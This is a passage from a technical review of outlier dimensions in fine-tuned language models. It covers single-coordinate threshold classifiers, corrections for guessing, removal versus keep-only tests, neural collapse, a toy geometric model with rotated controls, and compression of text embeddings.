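| RoBERTa | 19.23 | 94.35 → 63.85 | 92.78 → 59.69 | 90.99 → 81.53 | 76.56 → 70.31 | 86.15 → 80.70 |

One coordinate chosen without labels classified film reviews almost exactly as accurately as the whole model in GPT-2, but little better than chance in DistilBERT. Rudman and colleagues conclude that the highest-variance coordinate holds enough information to do the task in GPT-2, ALBERT and the two larger Pythia models, but not in the other four models. They warn against generalising from BERT or RoBERTa to all language models, which much of the earlier work had done.

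### Correcting for guessing

The relative loss can make a bad result look good, because it measures accuracy from zero rather than from the score of a trivial classifier. On MRPC, 68.38% of the validation pairs are paraphrases, so a classifier that always answers "paraphrase" scores 68.38%. GPT-2's full score of 78.92% is 10.54 points above that, and the threshold's 74.08% is 5.70 points above it. The reported loss is 6.13%, but the threshold keeps only 54% (5.70/10.54) of GPT-2's gain over always answering "paraphrase".

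The same correction works for other tasks. In GLUE's validation data, the larger class makes up about 51% of SST-2 and QNLI and 63% of QQP. The next table shows what percentage of the full model's gain over guessing is kept by the single coordinate.

| Model | SST-2 | QNLI | QQP | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 | 95 | 91 | 54 |
| ALBERT | 82 | 92 | 83 | 61 |
| Pythia-160M | 93 | 93 | 87 | none |
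| Pythia-410M | 95 | 100 | 76 | none |
| Pythia-70M | 60 | 42 | 33 | 16 |
| BERT | 65 | 48 | 19 | 47 |
| DistilBERT | 9 | 43 | 33 | 51 |
| RoBERTa | 30 | 22 | 66 | 69 |

The results for GPT-2 and ALBERT on SST-2, QNLI and QQP remain strong after the correction, but those on MRPC look much worse. Pythia-160M's threshold scored slightly below the guessing rate on MRPC, although its reported loss is only 8.38%. A model that had learned nothing could have a relative loss of zero, since it would have no gain over guessing to lose. This is roughly why Pythia-70M loses only 2.12% on RTE, where its full accuracy is 55.14% and the larger class makes up about 53% of the data.

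The figures for Pythia-410M need extra caution because all ten of its accuracies in the first table are, to within rounding, whole multiples of 1/128. An average over four runs on QNLI's validation set, which has more than 5,000 examples, would rarely be such a multiple, and it is even less likely that all ten accuracies across five tasks would be. This would happen if Rudman and colleagues had scored the model on just 32 texts per seed, the batch size they list for it, or 128 across the four runs. If so, both classifiers got 117 of 128 texts right on QNLI, and the 2.3-point loss on SST-2 is a difference of three texts.

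### Trying every coordinate in turn

Rudman and colleagues also fitted a threshold to each coordinate separately, as Matton and de Oliveira had done with BERT on IMDB. In most models, some coordinate did far better than the one with the highest variance:

| Model | Average loss, highest-variance coordinate | Average loss, best coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 19.23 | 0.43 |
| BERT | 16.33 | 1.50 |
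| ALBERT | 6.12 | 1.90 |
| GPT-2 | 2.85 | 2.48 |
| Pythia-410M | 11.44 | 3.9 |
| DistilBERT | 19.12 | 4.44 |
| Pythia-160M | 7.48 | 5.20 |
| Pythia-70M | 12.58 | 10.27 |

RoBERTa has the largest loss of any model with its highest-variance coordinate but the smallest with its best one. For BERT on QNLI, the coordinate with the highest variance loses 22.66%, while the one with the fifth-highest loses only 0.56%. On most tasks, every model except Pythia-70M has at least one coordinate that is nearly enough on its own. The large differences between models in the main experiment mostly reflect whether the highest-variance coordinate happens to be a good one for the task.

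The best-coordinate scores are less trustworthy than the main results because Rudman and colleagues may have chosen the best coordinate on the same data they used to score it. They fitted the thresholds on training data, but their appendix has no mention of separate data for choosing the coordinate, and they report the maximum score on the same validation data as their other results. Choosing the coordinate on that data would inflate its score through luck. On RTE, which has 277 validation examples, the best of 768 random guessers would score about 60% in a single run, or about 55% if each guesser's scores were averaged over four runs before choosing the best.

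They probably did average first. In six cases, such as GPT-2 on SST-2, the "best" coordinate scored slightly lower than the highest-variance one (91.43% against 91.69%). This cannot happen if one takes the maximum separately in each run on the same texts, but it can if one averages over seeds before choosing a coordinate. (It could also happen if they chose the coordinate on training data, which would remove the problem.)

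The paper highlights seven cases in which the best coordinate beat the full model, but they aren't good evidence that a single coordinate can improve on the full vector. Five are on RTE, the smallest of the validation sets, and two of those scores, 55.69% for DistilBERT and 55.59% for Pythia-70M, are about what chance would produce. The other two cases come from Pythia-410M. If its scores are based on 128 answers, the best coordinate beat the full model by three answers on QNLI and five on QQP.

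There is better evidence that coordinates with higher variance tend to classify more accurately. In BERT, ALBERT and GPT-2, the most accurate coordinate was, on average, at or above the 97th percentile of variance. One likely reason is that a large gap between the two classes on a coordinate is enough to give it high variance. On RTE, the link was mild in BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa and weaker still in DistilBERT and the Pythia models. On MRPC, it did not appear in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, which were barely better than guessing. Rudman and colleagues suggest that RTE is hard for these models. When the full model has learned little about a task, no coordinate can carry much information about the class.

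The fixed search grid may also strengthen the link slightly. In fine-tuned BERT, the highest variance averages 4.87, so a typical coordinate has a variance of at most about 1. The grid's steps of 0.5 are therefore half a standard deviation or more, which leaves few useful thresholds. This matters little when the classes are balanced and the mean is a good threshold, but it could lower the accuracy of low-variance coordinates on QQP and MRPC.

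### Outliers before and after fine-tuning

Rudman and colleagues report that coordinates that are outliers in the pre-trained model remain outliers after fine-tuning, whatever the task or seed. This fits GPT-2 best, where the three coordinates with the highest variance stayed the same. RoBERTa also has coordinates that were outliers in every run. But in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, no coordinate was an outlier in more than 70% of runs, so the claim does not hold across all eight models.

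Persistence is only part of what happened, because fine-tuning also changed the number of outliers and their size:

| Model | Outliers before | Outliers after | Highest variance before | Highest variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2 | 62 | 0.10 | 4.87 |
| ALBERT | 3 | 60 | 3.74 | 9.30 |
| DistilBERT | 3 | 25 | 0.04 | 4.68 |
| RoBERTa | 4 | 64 | 0.02 | 13.45 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 8 | 619.18 | 3,511.82 |
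| Pythia-70M | 2 | 4 | 13.49 | 61.54 |
| Pythia-160M | 35 | 27 | 32.71 | 9.85 |
| Pythia-410M | 11 | 129 | 12.15 | 6.48 |

The "after" counts include every coordinate that qualified as an outlier in any of the twenty fine-tuning runs (five tasks with four seeds each), so a single fine-tuned BERT may have far fewer than 62 outliers. But at least 60 of the 62 were not outliers before fine-tuning. GPT-2 gained at most a handful, and the variance of its largest existing outlier grew almost sixfold.

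This difference helps explain the main result. In GPT-2, the coordinate with the highest variance was already extreme before fine-tuning, and afterwards it separated the classes. In BERT, dozens of coordinates became outliers during fine-tuning, and the one with the highest variance was often a poor choice for separating the classes.

### Does the coordinate drive the decision?

According to the paper's abstract, the value in a single outlier dimension "drives downstream model decisions". The experiment cannot establish that the fine-tuned model uses that value this way. Rudman and colleagues kept one dimension and fitted a new threshold to it, but they never removed that dimension from a fine-tuned model to see whether its answers changed. Their own scan also found other dimensions that classify about as well, so a model could lose one of them and still classify well.

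The paper also doesn't report how often the threshold and the model assign the same label. For GPT-2 on SST-2, their accuracies are consistent with agreement on anywhere from 83% of the reviews to nearly all of them. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show which coordinates the head relied on.

The claim may still be true of GPT-2. Its largest outlier dimension has a variance of about 3,500, or a standard deviation of about 59. With a weight of only 0.02 in the head, a change of one standard deviation in this dimension would shift the logit by about 1.2. The dimension should therefore have a large effect on the output unless training gave it an unusually small weight. Reporting the head's weights would have helped settle this.

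A direct test would keep the trained head fixed and replace the coordinate in the final vector with its mean, or with its value from another text. If accuracy on SST-2 then fell from 92% to near 50%, the decision would depend on that coordinate. If accuracy stayed at 92%, the other coordinates would be enough. Repeating the test on other high-variance coordinates would show whether the effect is specific to this one.

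The earlier removal experiments cannot replace this test. Kovaleva and colleagues removed coordinates from every layer of fine-tuned BERT, choosing them by their LayerNorm parameters. In a large version of GPT-2 that they had not fine-tuned, disabling one coordinate raised the language-modelling loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, while disabling six together raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of more than 300. Timkey and van Schijndel also tested GPT-2 without fine-tuning it. GPT-2, which has the best keep-only result, therefore has no matching removal result as a fine-tuned classifier.

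### Both tests on larger models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the threshold experiment. Rudman and colleagues studied only two-class tasks and models of up to 410 million parameters, and they say they didn't examine the effect of model size. In *On the Analysis and Distillation of Emergent Outlier Properties in Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhao, Singh and colleagues extended the earlier findings on outliers to encoder-decoder models and instruction-tuned models.

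Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) published the closest extension, *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*. They had eight pre-trained models, with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters each, predict the next token after 50,000 Wikipedia passages. They counted a last-layer coordinate as an outlier if its typical value was among the most extreme 1% of all values in that layer. They then zeroed either the outliers (a removal test) or all the other coordinates (a keep-only test), leaving the model's own output layer in place. The table gives next-token accuracy in percent.

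| Model | Outliers | Full model | Outliers removed | Only outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 |

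In six of the eight models, removing the outliers lowered performance by 5 to 19 points, although they make up less than 1% of the coordinates. Removing the same number of random coordinates never lowered it by more than 0.1 points. These drops also show that outliers in the last layer can substantially affect predictions, which would not have been expected from Timkey and van Schijndel's results for GPT-2 and XLNet.

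Keeping only the outliers left little accuracy, and guessing common words accounts for most of what remained. The words *the* and *a* together make up 7.5% of the correct answers. *The* is the more common of the two, so always guessing it would score at least 3.75%, which is more than Mistral, Llama and Qwen scored with only their outliers. With only 36 coordinates left, Pythia-12B predicted *the* for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and used 195 different tokens, compared with 7,504 normally.

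Macocco and colleagues conclude that in most of these models the outliers push predictions towards common words, and that the other coordinates together outweigh them when a rarer word fits better. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outliers added about as much to the logits of those common words as the remaining 5,084 coordinates. Removing the outliers made the model predict common words less often.

Puccetti and colleagues had found the opposite in BERT, which predicted common words more often without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the two studies used different types of model and defined outliers differently. The studies also removed outliers in different places. Puccetti and colleagues zeroed them in every layer, which disturbed everything computed afterwards.

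These outliers have extreme values on at least half of all inputs, so part of their push towards common words may be nearly constant. Zeroing them removes that constant part too, whereas replacing them with their means would have kept it.

Predicting one token out of tens of thousands is also very different from choosing between two classes, and Macocco and colleagues did not fine-tune their models, so their results don't contradict those for GPT-2 on SST-2. But they do show that removal and keep-only tests can disagree for outlier dimensions.

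### Why outlier dimensions form

The uneven frequency of tokens in pre-training data may cause outlier dimensions, but the evidence is weaker than Rudman and colleagues suggest when they write that it does and that the field agrees. In Puccetti and colleagues' pre-training experiment, replacing common tokens with rare ones greatly reduced the damage from removing outliers, but it also lowered the full model's MNLI accuracy from 79.6% to 76.8%. Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that removing outliers could have done less damage partly because the model was weaker.

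Puccetti and colleagues also pre-trained a version with about a tenth as many separator tokens, the very frequent markers between sentences. Removing this version's worst outlier lowered performance by 31.8 points, compared with 12.7 in the ordinary version. If the frequency of separators were the main cause, its outliers should have mattered less. They suggest that this model had only one damaging outlier and so relied on it more heavily.

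Outliers also appear in an image model, where removing two coordinates lowered accuracy on a 100-class task from 92.5% to 84.9%. Word frequency cannot be the cause there, though some other imbalance in the data might be. The optimizer also matters. Diego Caples found that models trained without Adam did not develop such privileged axes.

More recent research has focused on *massive activations*, a related phenomenon in which a few coordinates reach enormous values at particular tokens, usually the first. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) describes the leading explanation. Each attention head's weights over the tokens it can draw on must sum to 1, so when none of those tokens is useful, the weight collects on an uninformative one, called an attention sink. The massive activations mark that token and keep this pattern stable. Puccetti and colleagues saw a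 similar pattern in BERT, where many heads concentrate on special tokens and punctuation. The pattern disappeared when they removed the outliers.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, followed these coordinates through training. Three versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in their random seed have no overlap among their three largest coordinates. In the version they tracked, the final three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Which coordinates become the largest therefore seems to depend on chance early in training. Similarly, Puccetti and colleagues found that a BERT-base trained from another seed had its outliers at positions 218 and 674 instead of 308 and 381.

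Training settings also control the size of massive activations. McClendon and colleagues varied *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each training step. The peak size was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak. When they switched decay off near the peak, the overall scale of the activations kept rising. They ran these experiments on a small model with 51 million parameters, and it is uncertain whether the same rule holds in much larger models.

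These findings may explain little about the coordinate in Rudman and colleagues' threshold rule. That coordinate comes from the last layer, where massive activations have usually faded, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). Macocco and colleagues found none in the last layers of their eight models. Token frequency, attention sinks and weight decay also explain coordinates that become extreme in pre-training, before the model is trained on any class labels. Most of BERT's 62 outliers appeared only in fine-tuning, so they more likely come from how the network learns to separate the classes.

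## Why a few coordinates can suffice when the signal is spread over many

The redundancy in fine-tuned BERT and the link between a coordinate's variance and its accuracy could both follow from a simple geometry. Suppose the texts of each class form a tight cluster, and the line joining the two clusters runs at an angle to the model's axes. Most coordinates then carry some of the class signal, even if none has a special role. Research on image classifiers describes how such clusters form.

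### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens to an image classifier when training continues after it has almost stopped making errors on its training images. They trained three types of network on seven datasets for 300 to 350 epochs (passes through the data) and measured the vectors that enter the final linear layer. They called the pattern they found *neural collapse*. It has four parts:

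- NC1: the vectors of each class draw together until they almost coincide with the class mean.
- NC2: measured from the overall mean, the class means become equally long and point as far away from each other as possible.
- NC3: each class's weights in the final layer line up with that class's mean.
- NC4: the classifier comes to choose the class with the nearest mean.

If the K classes are equal in size, their means add up to zero once the overall mean is subtracted. Each mean can then be calculated from the others, so together they span at most K − 1 dimensions. Two means lie on a line, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a tetrahedron. When NC1 holds completely, all variation among the training vectors lies in these K − 1 dimensions, even if each vector has 768 coordinates.

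The limit of K − 1 dimensions holds for any K points, so it is not evidence of collapse. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves that the average cosine between K centred means of equal length is always −1/(K − 1), the value NC2 predicts, even if the network has learned nothing, so matching that average is not evidence of collapse either. With two classes, NC2 always holds, because two centred means always have equal length and point in opposite directions. For a two-class sentiment classifier, the important question is therefore how small the scatter within each class is compared with the distance between the classes (NC1).

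Neural collapse can also occur in any orientation relative to the native basis. Papyan and colleagues define the arrangement of class means only up to rotation, so the means in a fully collapsed two-class model could differ in just one coordinate or in all 768.

### How far fine-tuned language models collapse

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness*, list the conditions under which collapse usually appears: the training loss should approach zero, the labels should be clean, the classes should be balanced, and there should be no more classes than coordinates. Word prediction in BERT doesn't meet the last condition, because there are 30,522 possible tokens and only 768 coordinates. A two-class sentiment task is much closer to the image tasks, although a few epochs of fine-tuning may not bring the loss near zero.

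The most direct measurement in fine-tuned BERT suggests that collapse is only partial. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT-base to detect toxic comments and to recognise entailment on MNLI. They tracked a standard measure of NC1, which compares the scatter within classes with the separation between class means and approaches zero under full collapse. It fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps.

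However, they apparently measured much more than the vector that the classification head receives. Their vectors had 168,960 numbers for the toxic comments and 98,304 for MNLI, exactly enough for 220 and 128 token vectors of 768 numbers each. The vectors of ordinary words vary for many reasons unrelated to the class, so the classification token's vector may have collapsed further than these results suggest.

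Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, examined the classification token on a dataset of questions with 50 labels. They divided its vectors into groups that each contain only one label and occupy regions that don't overlap. BERT-base's vectors formed 162 groups before fine-tuning and 51 afterwards, almost one per label. In BERT-tiny, a version with two layers and 128 coordinates, the number fell from 399 to 51. This is weaker than neural collapse, because the vectors within a group can still be widely scattered. On four tasks that label words instead of whole texts, BERT-base already had one group per label before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning moved the groups further apart.

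The choice of optimizer also affects collapse. Matton and de Oliveira used AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, compared six optimizers in about 3,900 training runs on small image classifiers and found that AdamW does not produce full neural collapse. But in one typical comparison, NC1 still fell by 97.2% from its starting value under AdamW, compared with 99.5% under Adam. AdamW did much worse on NC3, and the class weight vectors did not sum to zero, as they must in full collapse. A non-zero sum doesn't affect predictions, since adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all the logits by the same amount. AdamW therefore allows the part of collapse that matters here, at least in networks trained for 200 epochs, though Matton and de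 Oliveira's models converged in under four.

New data may not collapse even when the training data do. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports an image classifier whose training images collapsed while its test images did not. Zhou and Srikumar likewise found that fine-tuning made the arrangement of labels in training and test data less similar. In the four-layer BERT-small, the correlation between training and test distances fell from 0.96 to 0.72 for part-of-speech labels. Keep-only tests measure accuracy on test data, so their results depend on how scattered the test data are.

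Collapse is much weaker in models that predict the next token, though *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) reports that it generally increases with model size and training. Abrahao argues that the remaining scatter serves a purpose. He split the variance in 14 pre-trained models into differences between broad categories of next token, differences between tokens in a category, and differences between contexts that precede the same token. In all but one model, context accounted for 79–91% of the variance and categories for only 4–12%. A model that must choose among thousands of tokens needs much of this contextual information, while a model fine-tuned for two classes can discard whatever doesn't help to separate them.

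### A model with one direction

A simple calculation shows how much a partly collapsed vector can reveal through a few coordinates. It is an illustration and does not come from any of the papers. Its numbers follow from its assumptions, and nobody has measured them in a trained model. Suppose the final vector of a two-class model is

h = μ + t·v + noise

Here μ is the average vector, t is a decision variable whose sign gives the class, and v is a direction of length 1. The noise is normally distributed and independent in each coordinate, with the same standard deviation σ. The variance of coordinate i is then

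v_i² · Var(t) + σ²

If t is +1 for half of the texts and −1 for the other half, Var(t) is 1. The values of coordinate i form two bell curves, centred v_i above and v_i below its average. A threshold halfway between them classifies with accuracy

Φ(|v_i| / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. For several coordinates, |v_i| becomes the square root of the sum of their v_i².

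Variance and accuracy both rise with |v_i|, so the coordinate with the highest variance is also the most accurate. This alone would produce the link between variance and accuracy that Rudman and colleagues observed.

Now let the vector have 768 coordinates and let σ be 1/√768, or about 0.036. The noise variances of all the coordinates add up to 1, the same as the variance due to the class. Half of the total variance is therefore within the classes, which is far from complete collapse. But only 1/768 of the noise variance lies along v, so a classifier that uses all the coordinates makes practically no errors.

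If v has the same weight in every coordinate, each v_i equals σ, and one coordinate gives an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84.1%. Two coordinates give Φ(√2), or 92.1%, and five give Φ(√5), or 98.7%. If v lies entirely on one coordinate, that coordinate gives nearly 100% and each of the others gives 50%.

A randomly rotated basis gives a third pattern. The entries of v are then approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1/√768, and the noise looks the same as before, because rotation does not change independent noise of equal size. The accuracies of single coordinates are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, with an average of 75%, and the best of the 768 scores about 99.9%.

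| Accuracy in percent, unless stated otherwise | v spread evenly | v on one coordinate | Randomly rotated axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single coordinate | 84.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 |
| Best single coordinate | 84.1 | about 100 | about 99.9 |
| Five coordinates chosen at random, on average | 98.7 | 50.3 | 96.2 |
| All coordinates except the best | about 100 | 50.0 | about 100 |
| Number of coordinates to remove, best first, before accuracy falls below 99% | 763 | 1 | about 587 |
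| Coordinates with at least five times the average variance | 0 | 1 | about 2 |

These figures assume a classifier fitted to the remaining coordinates. The model's own head would do equally well if its weights were proportional to v and the experimenter replaced deleted values with their means.

The best coordinate classifies almost perfectly whether the whole signal lies on one axis or the axes are random, so a keep-only test that reports only the best coordinate can't show that the native basis is special. Finding an accurate coordinate with unusually high variance doesn't show it either. A random basis would contain about two outlier dimensions by Rudman and colleagues' definition, and both would classify with at least 99.8% accuracy.

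If v lies on one coordinate, removing that coordinate leaves a classifier that does no better than chance with the remaining 767. If the axes are random, removing the best coordinate leaves the classifier as accurate as before, because even that coordinate holds only about 1.4% of the squared length of v.

If the signal were spread evenly, so that every coordinate scored 84.1%, the native basis would also be clearly different from a random one, in which some coordinates would be almost useless and others almost perfect.

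### Unequal and correlated noise

Real noise is neither equal in all coordinates nor independent between them, and each departure breaks some of the model's predictions.

When noise differs between coordinates, a coordinate's accuracy depends on |v_i|/σ_i, while its variance depends on v_i² + σ_i². Suppose coordinate A has a signal of 0.03 and a noise standard deviation of 0.20, and coordinate B has a signal of 0.06 and a noise standard deviation of 0.03. A has about nine times the variance of B, but its accuracy is only 56%, compared with 97.7% for B. Something like this must happen in BERT on QNLI, where Rudman and colleagues found that the coordinate with the highest variance classified much less accurately than the one with the fifth-highest.

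GPT-2 also violates the assumption of equal noise. Its largest outlier was already extreme before fine-tuning, when the model had seen no class labels, and fine-tuning raised that outlier's variance almost sixfold. If the earlier variance remained as noise and the class signal supplied all of the increase, the signal would be about 2.2 times the standard deviation of the noise, enough for a threshold to recover t about 98% of the time. By this rough calculation, a coordinate that was extreme for other reasons could become a good classifier.

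Correlated noise can make extra coordinates much less useful. If half of each coordinate's noise variance in the evenly spread case comes from a source that all of them share, one coordinate still gives 84.1%, but five give only 90.2% and all 768 give 92.1%. Averaging reduces the independent noise but not the shared part, which has the same effect as an error in t itself.

Matton and de Oliveira's IMDB model seems to be an extreme case, since its good coordinates mostly fail on the same reviews. Most of its errors would then come from errors in t, and few from independent noise in single coordinates.

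Correlated noise can also make a coordinate with no class signal useful. Suppose coordinate 1 is t plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and coordinate 2 is only that same noise. Coordinate 1 alone gives 84.1% accuracy and coordinate 2 alone gives 50%, but subtracting coordinate 2 from coordinate 1 leaves t and gives 100%. Ranking the coordinates by their individual accuracy would put coordinate 2 last, although removing it lowers accuracy by about 16 points.

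Total scatter doesn't show which of these cases applies. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), which tracks how classes separate from layer to layer, divides the distance between two class means by a measure of total scatter within the classes, and notes that this differs from measuring scatter along the direction that separates the classes. In the evenly spread example, total scatter is the same whether the noise is independent or half-shared, but the full vector's accuracy is nearly 100% with independent noise and 92.1% with half-shared noise.

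With K > 2 classes, the single direction v becomes up to K − 1 directions. Under complete collapse, one coordinate could still separate any number of classes if no two class means had the same value on it. But as K grows, the means get closer together on that coordinate, so the same amount of noise causes more errors. This may partly explain why BERT's best single coordinate did worse on AG-news and DBpedia than on IMDB, and why two coordinates were not enough on MNLI.

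### Distinguishing concentration from redundancy

In the example, the signal is concentrated when v lies on one coordinate. In the other two cases it is redundant, because many different small subsets of coordinates can replace the full vector.

The accuracy of each coordinate on its own helps distinguish concentration from redundancy. If the signal were concentrated, a few coordinates would score far above the rest, with a gap in between. Matton and de Oliveira plotted these accuracies for all three of their datasets and found no gaps, and on IMDB about 7% of the coordinates scored above 93%. This rules out pure concentration. The pattern also looks more like a random basis than an evenly spread signal, which would give all the coordinates similar scores. But single scores can miss coordinates that only help in combination, as the cancelling example shows.

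Keep-only and removal curves can detect such combinations. They show how accuracy changes as an experimenter keeps or removes more coordinates, both in random order and with the best first. Random subsets matter because a search can find the one good coordinate in a concentrated model, which a random choice will usually miss. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) applies this idea to a ResNet50 image network pre-trained on ImageNet and proposes that many random subsets of a layer's neurons perform about as well as the whole layer on a variety of tasks. Their performance depended heavily on the task and on how the network had been trained. Networks trained to resist deliberately altered images were much more redundant.

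The signal is redundant if accuracy stays high when only a few random coordinates are kept, and also when the best ones are removed. It is concentrated if removing the best few reduces accuracy to chance, even after a new classifier is fitted to the rest. Refitting matters because the original head may fail without a coordinate even when the remaining ones still carry the signal, for example because the removed coordinate added a constant to the head's output.

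None of these measurements shows whether the native basis is special unless there is something to compare it with. For that, an experimenter needs a *rotated control*:

1. Multiply all the vectors by a random rotation matrix. If the test uses the model's own head, rotate its weights as well, so that the full model makes the same predictions as before.
2. Repeat the entire procedure on the new coordinates, including any search for the best ones, with the same division into training and test data.
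3. Do this for many random rotations and see where the native result falls among them.

Repeating the search in the rotated basis is essential because comparing the best of 768 native coordinates with an average rotated one would make the native basis look special even if it were random. In the example, this would mean comparing 99.9% with 75%.

The control should also compare the whole distribution of accuracies and the full curves, because the best scores may all be close to the maximum. If the signal lay on a single native coordinate, the best native score would be about 100% and the best rotated score about 99.9%, which would be hard to tell apart on a test set of a few thousand texts. The average scores would be 50.1% for native coordinates and 75% for rotated ones, and removing the best coordinate would ruin the classifier only in the native basis. If the native curves instead fell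 within the range of the rotated ones, a few native coordinates would classify about as well as a few from any random set of axes.

Matton and de Oliveira report neither a removal test nor a random rotation. Their principal components are a rotated basis, but they can't serve as a control because the method picks the directions with the most variance. In the one-direction model, the first component would be almost exactly v, so it would classify nearly perfectly however v was spread over the coordinates. Principal component analysis would find the same directions, with the same accuracy, if someone had rotated all the vectors beforehand. The good results with one to five components are therefore evidence that the class signal occupies few dimensions, but they don't show whether BERT's own axes are special.

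## Larger models: embeddings cut down to a few dimensions

Most of the evidence so far comes from models with fewer than half a billion parameters, each fine-tuned for a single task. Researchers have also run keep-only tests on language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to produce *text embeddings*. An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text and can be used for many tasks, such as classifying the text, grouping it with similar texts or finding it in a search. Longer vectors take more space to store and more time to compare, so the researchers wanted to know how much of each vector they could discard.

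### Eight coordinates out of 3,584

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, tested eight embedding models. Four take a written instruction with each text, for example to classify the sentiment of a film review. Three of these (gte-Qwen2, E5-mistral and SFR-2) have more than 7 billion parameters and produce 3,584 or 4,096 numbers per text. The fourth has 560 million parameters. The other four models are smaller and take either a short fixed prefix, such as "query:", or no prompt.

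Tsukagoshi and Sasano kept only the first few coordinates of each embedding. For classification, they fitted a new linear classifier to the shortened embeddings. With gte-Qwen2, they also tried randomly chosen coordinates and principal components. The table gives gte-Qwen2's average scores out of 100. The clustering score measures how well automatic groupings match the true categories. The retrieval score is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the search results, and the similarity score is a correlation with human ratings.

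| Dimensions kept | Classification, first | Classification, random | Classification, principal components | Clustering, first | Retrieval, first | Similarity, first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.34 | 72.87 | 84.86 | 22.88 | 0.39 | 38.43 |
| 8 | 85.73 | 85.42 | 85.22 | 56.13 | 4.78 | 66.49 |
| 32 | 87.16 | 86.79 | 85.31 | 66.08 | 41.43 | 78.19 |
| 128 | 86.85 | 86.79 | 85.40 | 67.52 | 62.17 | 81.52 |
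| 1,024 | 87.26 | 87.16 | 85.44 | 68.15 | 68.33 | 84.18 |
| All 3,584 | 87.15 | – | – | 68.40 | 69.22 | 84.76 |

With eight coordinates, or 0.2% of the original number, gte-Qwen2 lost only 1.4 points on classification. SFR-2 also lost little with eight. Both results are averages over the same five English datasets, four of which have only two classes: positive or negative Amazon reviews, positive or negative film reviews, toxic or harmless comments, and reviews that do or don't describe something contrary to fact. In the fifth, the classes are the five star ratings of Amazon reviews. A linear classifier uses one direction to separate two classes and at most four to separate five, so eight coordinates are more than any of these tasks requires.

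The 1.4-point average loss could reflect a loss of about 7 points on star ratings, the hardest task, if the other four scores stayed the same. Correcting for guessing makes little difference. If the classes were equally common, guessing would average 44%, and eight coordinates would keep about 97% of the full vector's gain over guessing.

Eight random coordinates of the gte-Qwen2 embedding did almost as well as the first eight. Fukuhata and Kano had to search thousands of pairs to find good ones in BERT, but these eight were picked at random, so selection cannot have inflated the score. By the definitions used earlier, the class signal in gte-Qwen2 is redundant.

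The results for gte-Qwen2 don't support the similar claim about clustering in the paper's abstract, that performance falls very little with less than 0.5% of the dimensions. The model's clustering score fell from 68.40 to 62.44 with only the first 16 coordinates (0.45%), and still fell by 2.4 points with 16 principal components. The figure in the body of the paper, around 128 dimensions for a negligible loss, is more accurate.

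### Why classification survives and retrieval does not

Classification needs little information about each text. One bit records which of two classes a text belongs to, and about 2.3 bits record which of five star ratings it has. A search engine needs more, because it has to distinguish a relevant document from many others on nearly the same subject.

Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, tested how far embeddings can be compressed by combining fewer dimensions with *quantization*, which stores each number with fewer bits. A full gte-Qwen2 embedding has 3,584 dimensions at 32 bits each, or 114,688 bits in total. With two principal components at four bits each, or eight bits in total, classification kept 99.5% of its original score. The best retrieval score at that size was 5.9% of the original.

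Eight bits can represent only 256 different vectors. In a collection of 100,000 documents, about 390 on average would share each vector, and the search engine could not tell those documents apart. Classifying documents into two classes requires only two of the 256 vectors.

Classification and retrieval also use the shortened vectors differently. In classification, a new classifier learns from labelled examples which coordinates to weight heavily and which to ignore. Retrieval compares vectors by cosine similarity, which has no weights to refit. This may explain part of the difference in robustness between the two tests.

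The instructions matter too: with a classification instruction, fewer directions account for most of the variation in the vectors than with a retrieval instruction, even on texts unrelated to the task. Tsukagoshi and Sasano embedded the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with instructions for different tasks and measured how evenly the variance was spread over all directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. For gte-Qwen2, the average was 0.005 with classification instructions and about 0.08 with retrieval instructions.

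### Few directions in every model, few coordinates in some

Kisako and colleagues tested five models on the same classification datasets, keeping either the first coordinates of the embeddings or their principal components. They computed the components from a sample of each dataset's embeddings, without using labels. The next table shows the best result with at most 0.1% of the original storage, as a percentage of each model's original score, with dimensions × bits in brackets.

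| Model | Coordinates in full | Classification, first coordinates | Classification, principal components | Retrieval, better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
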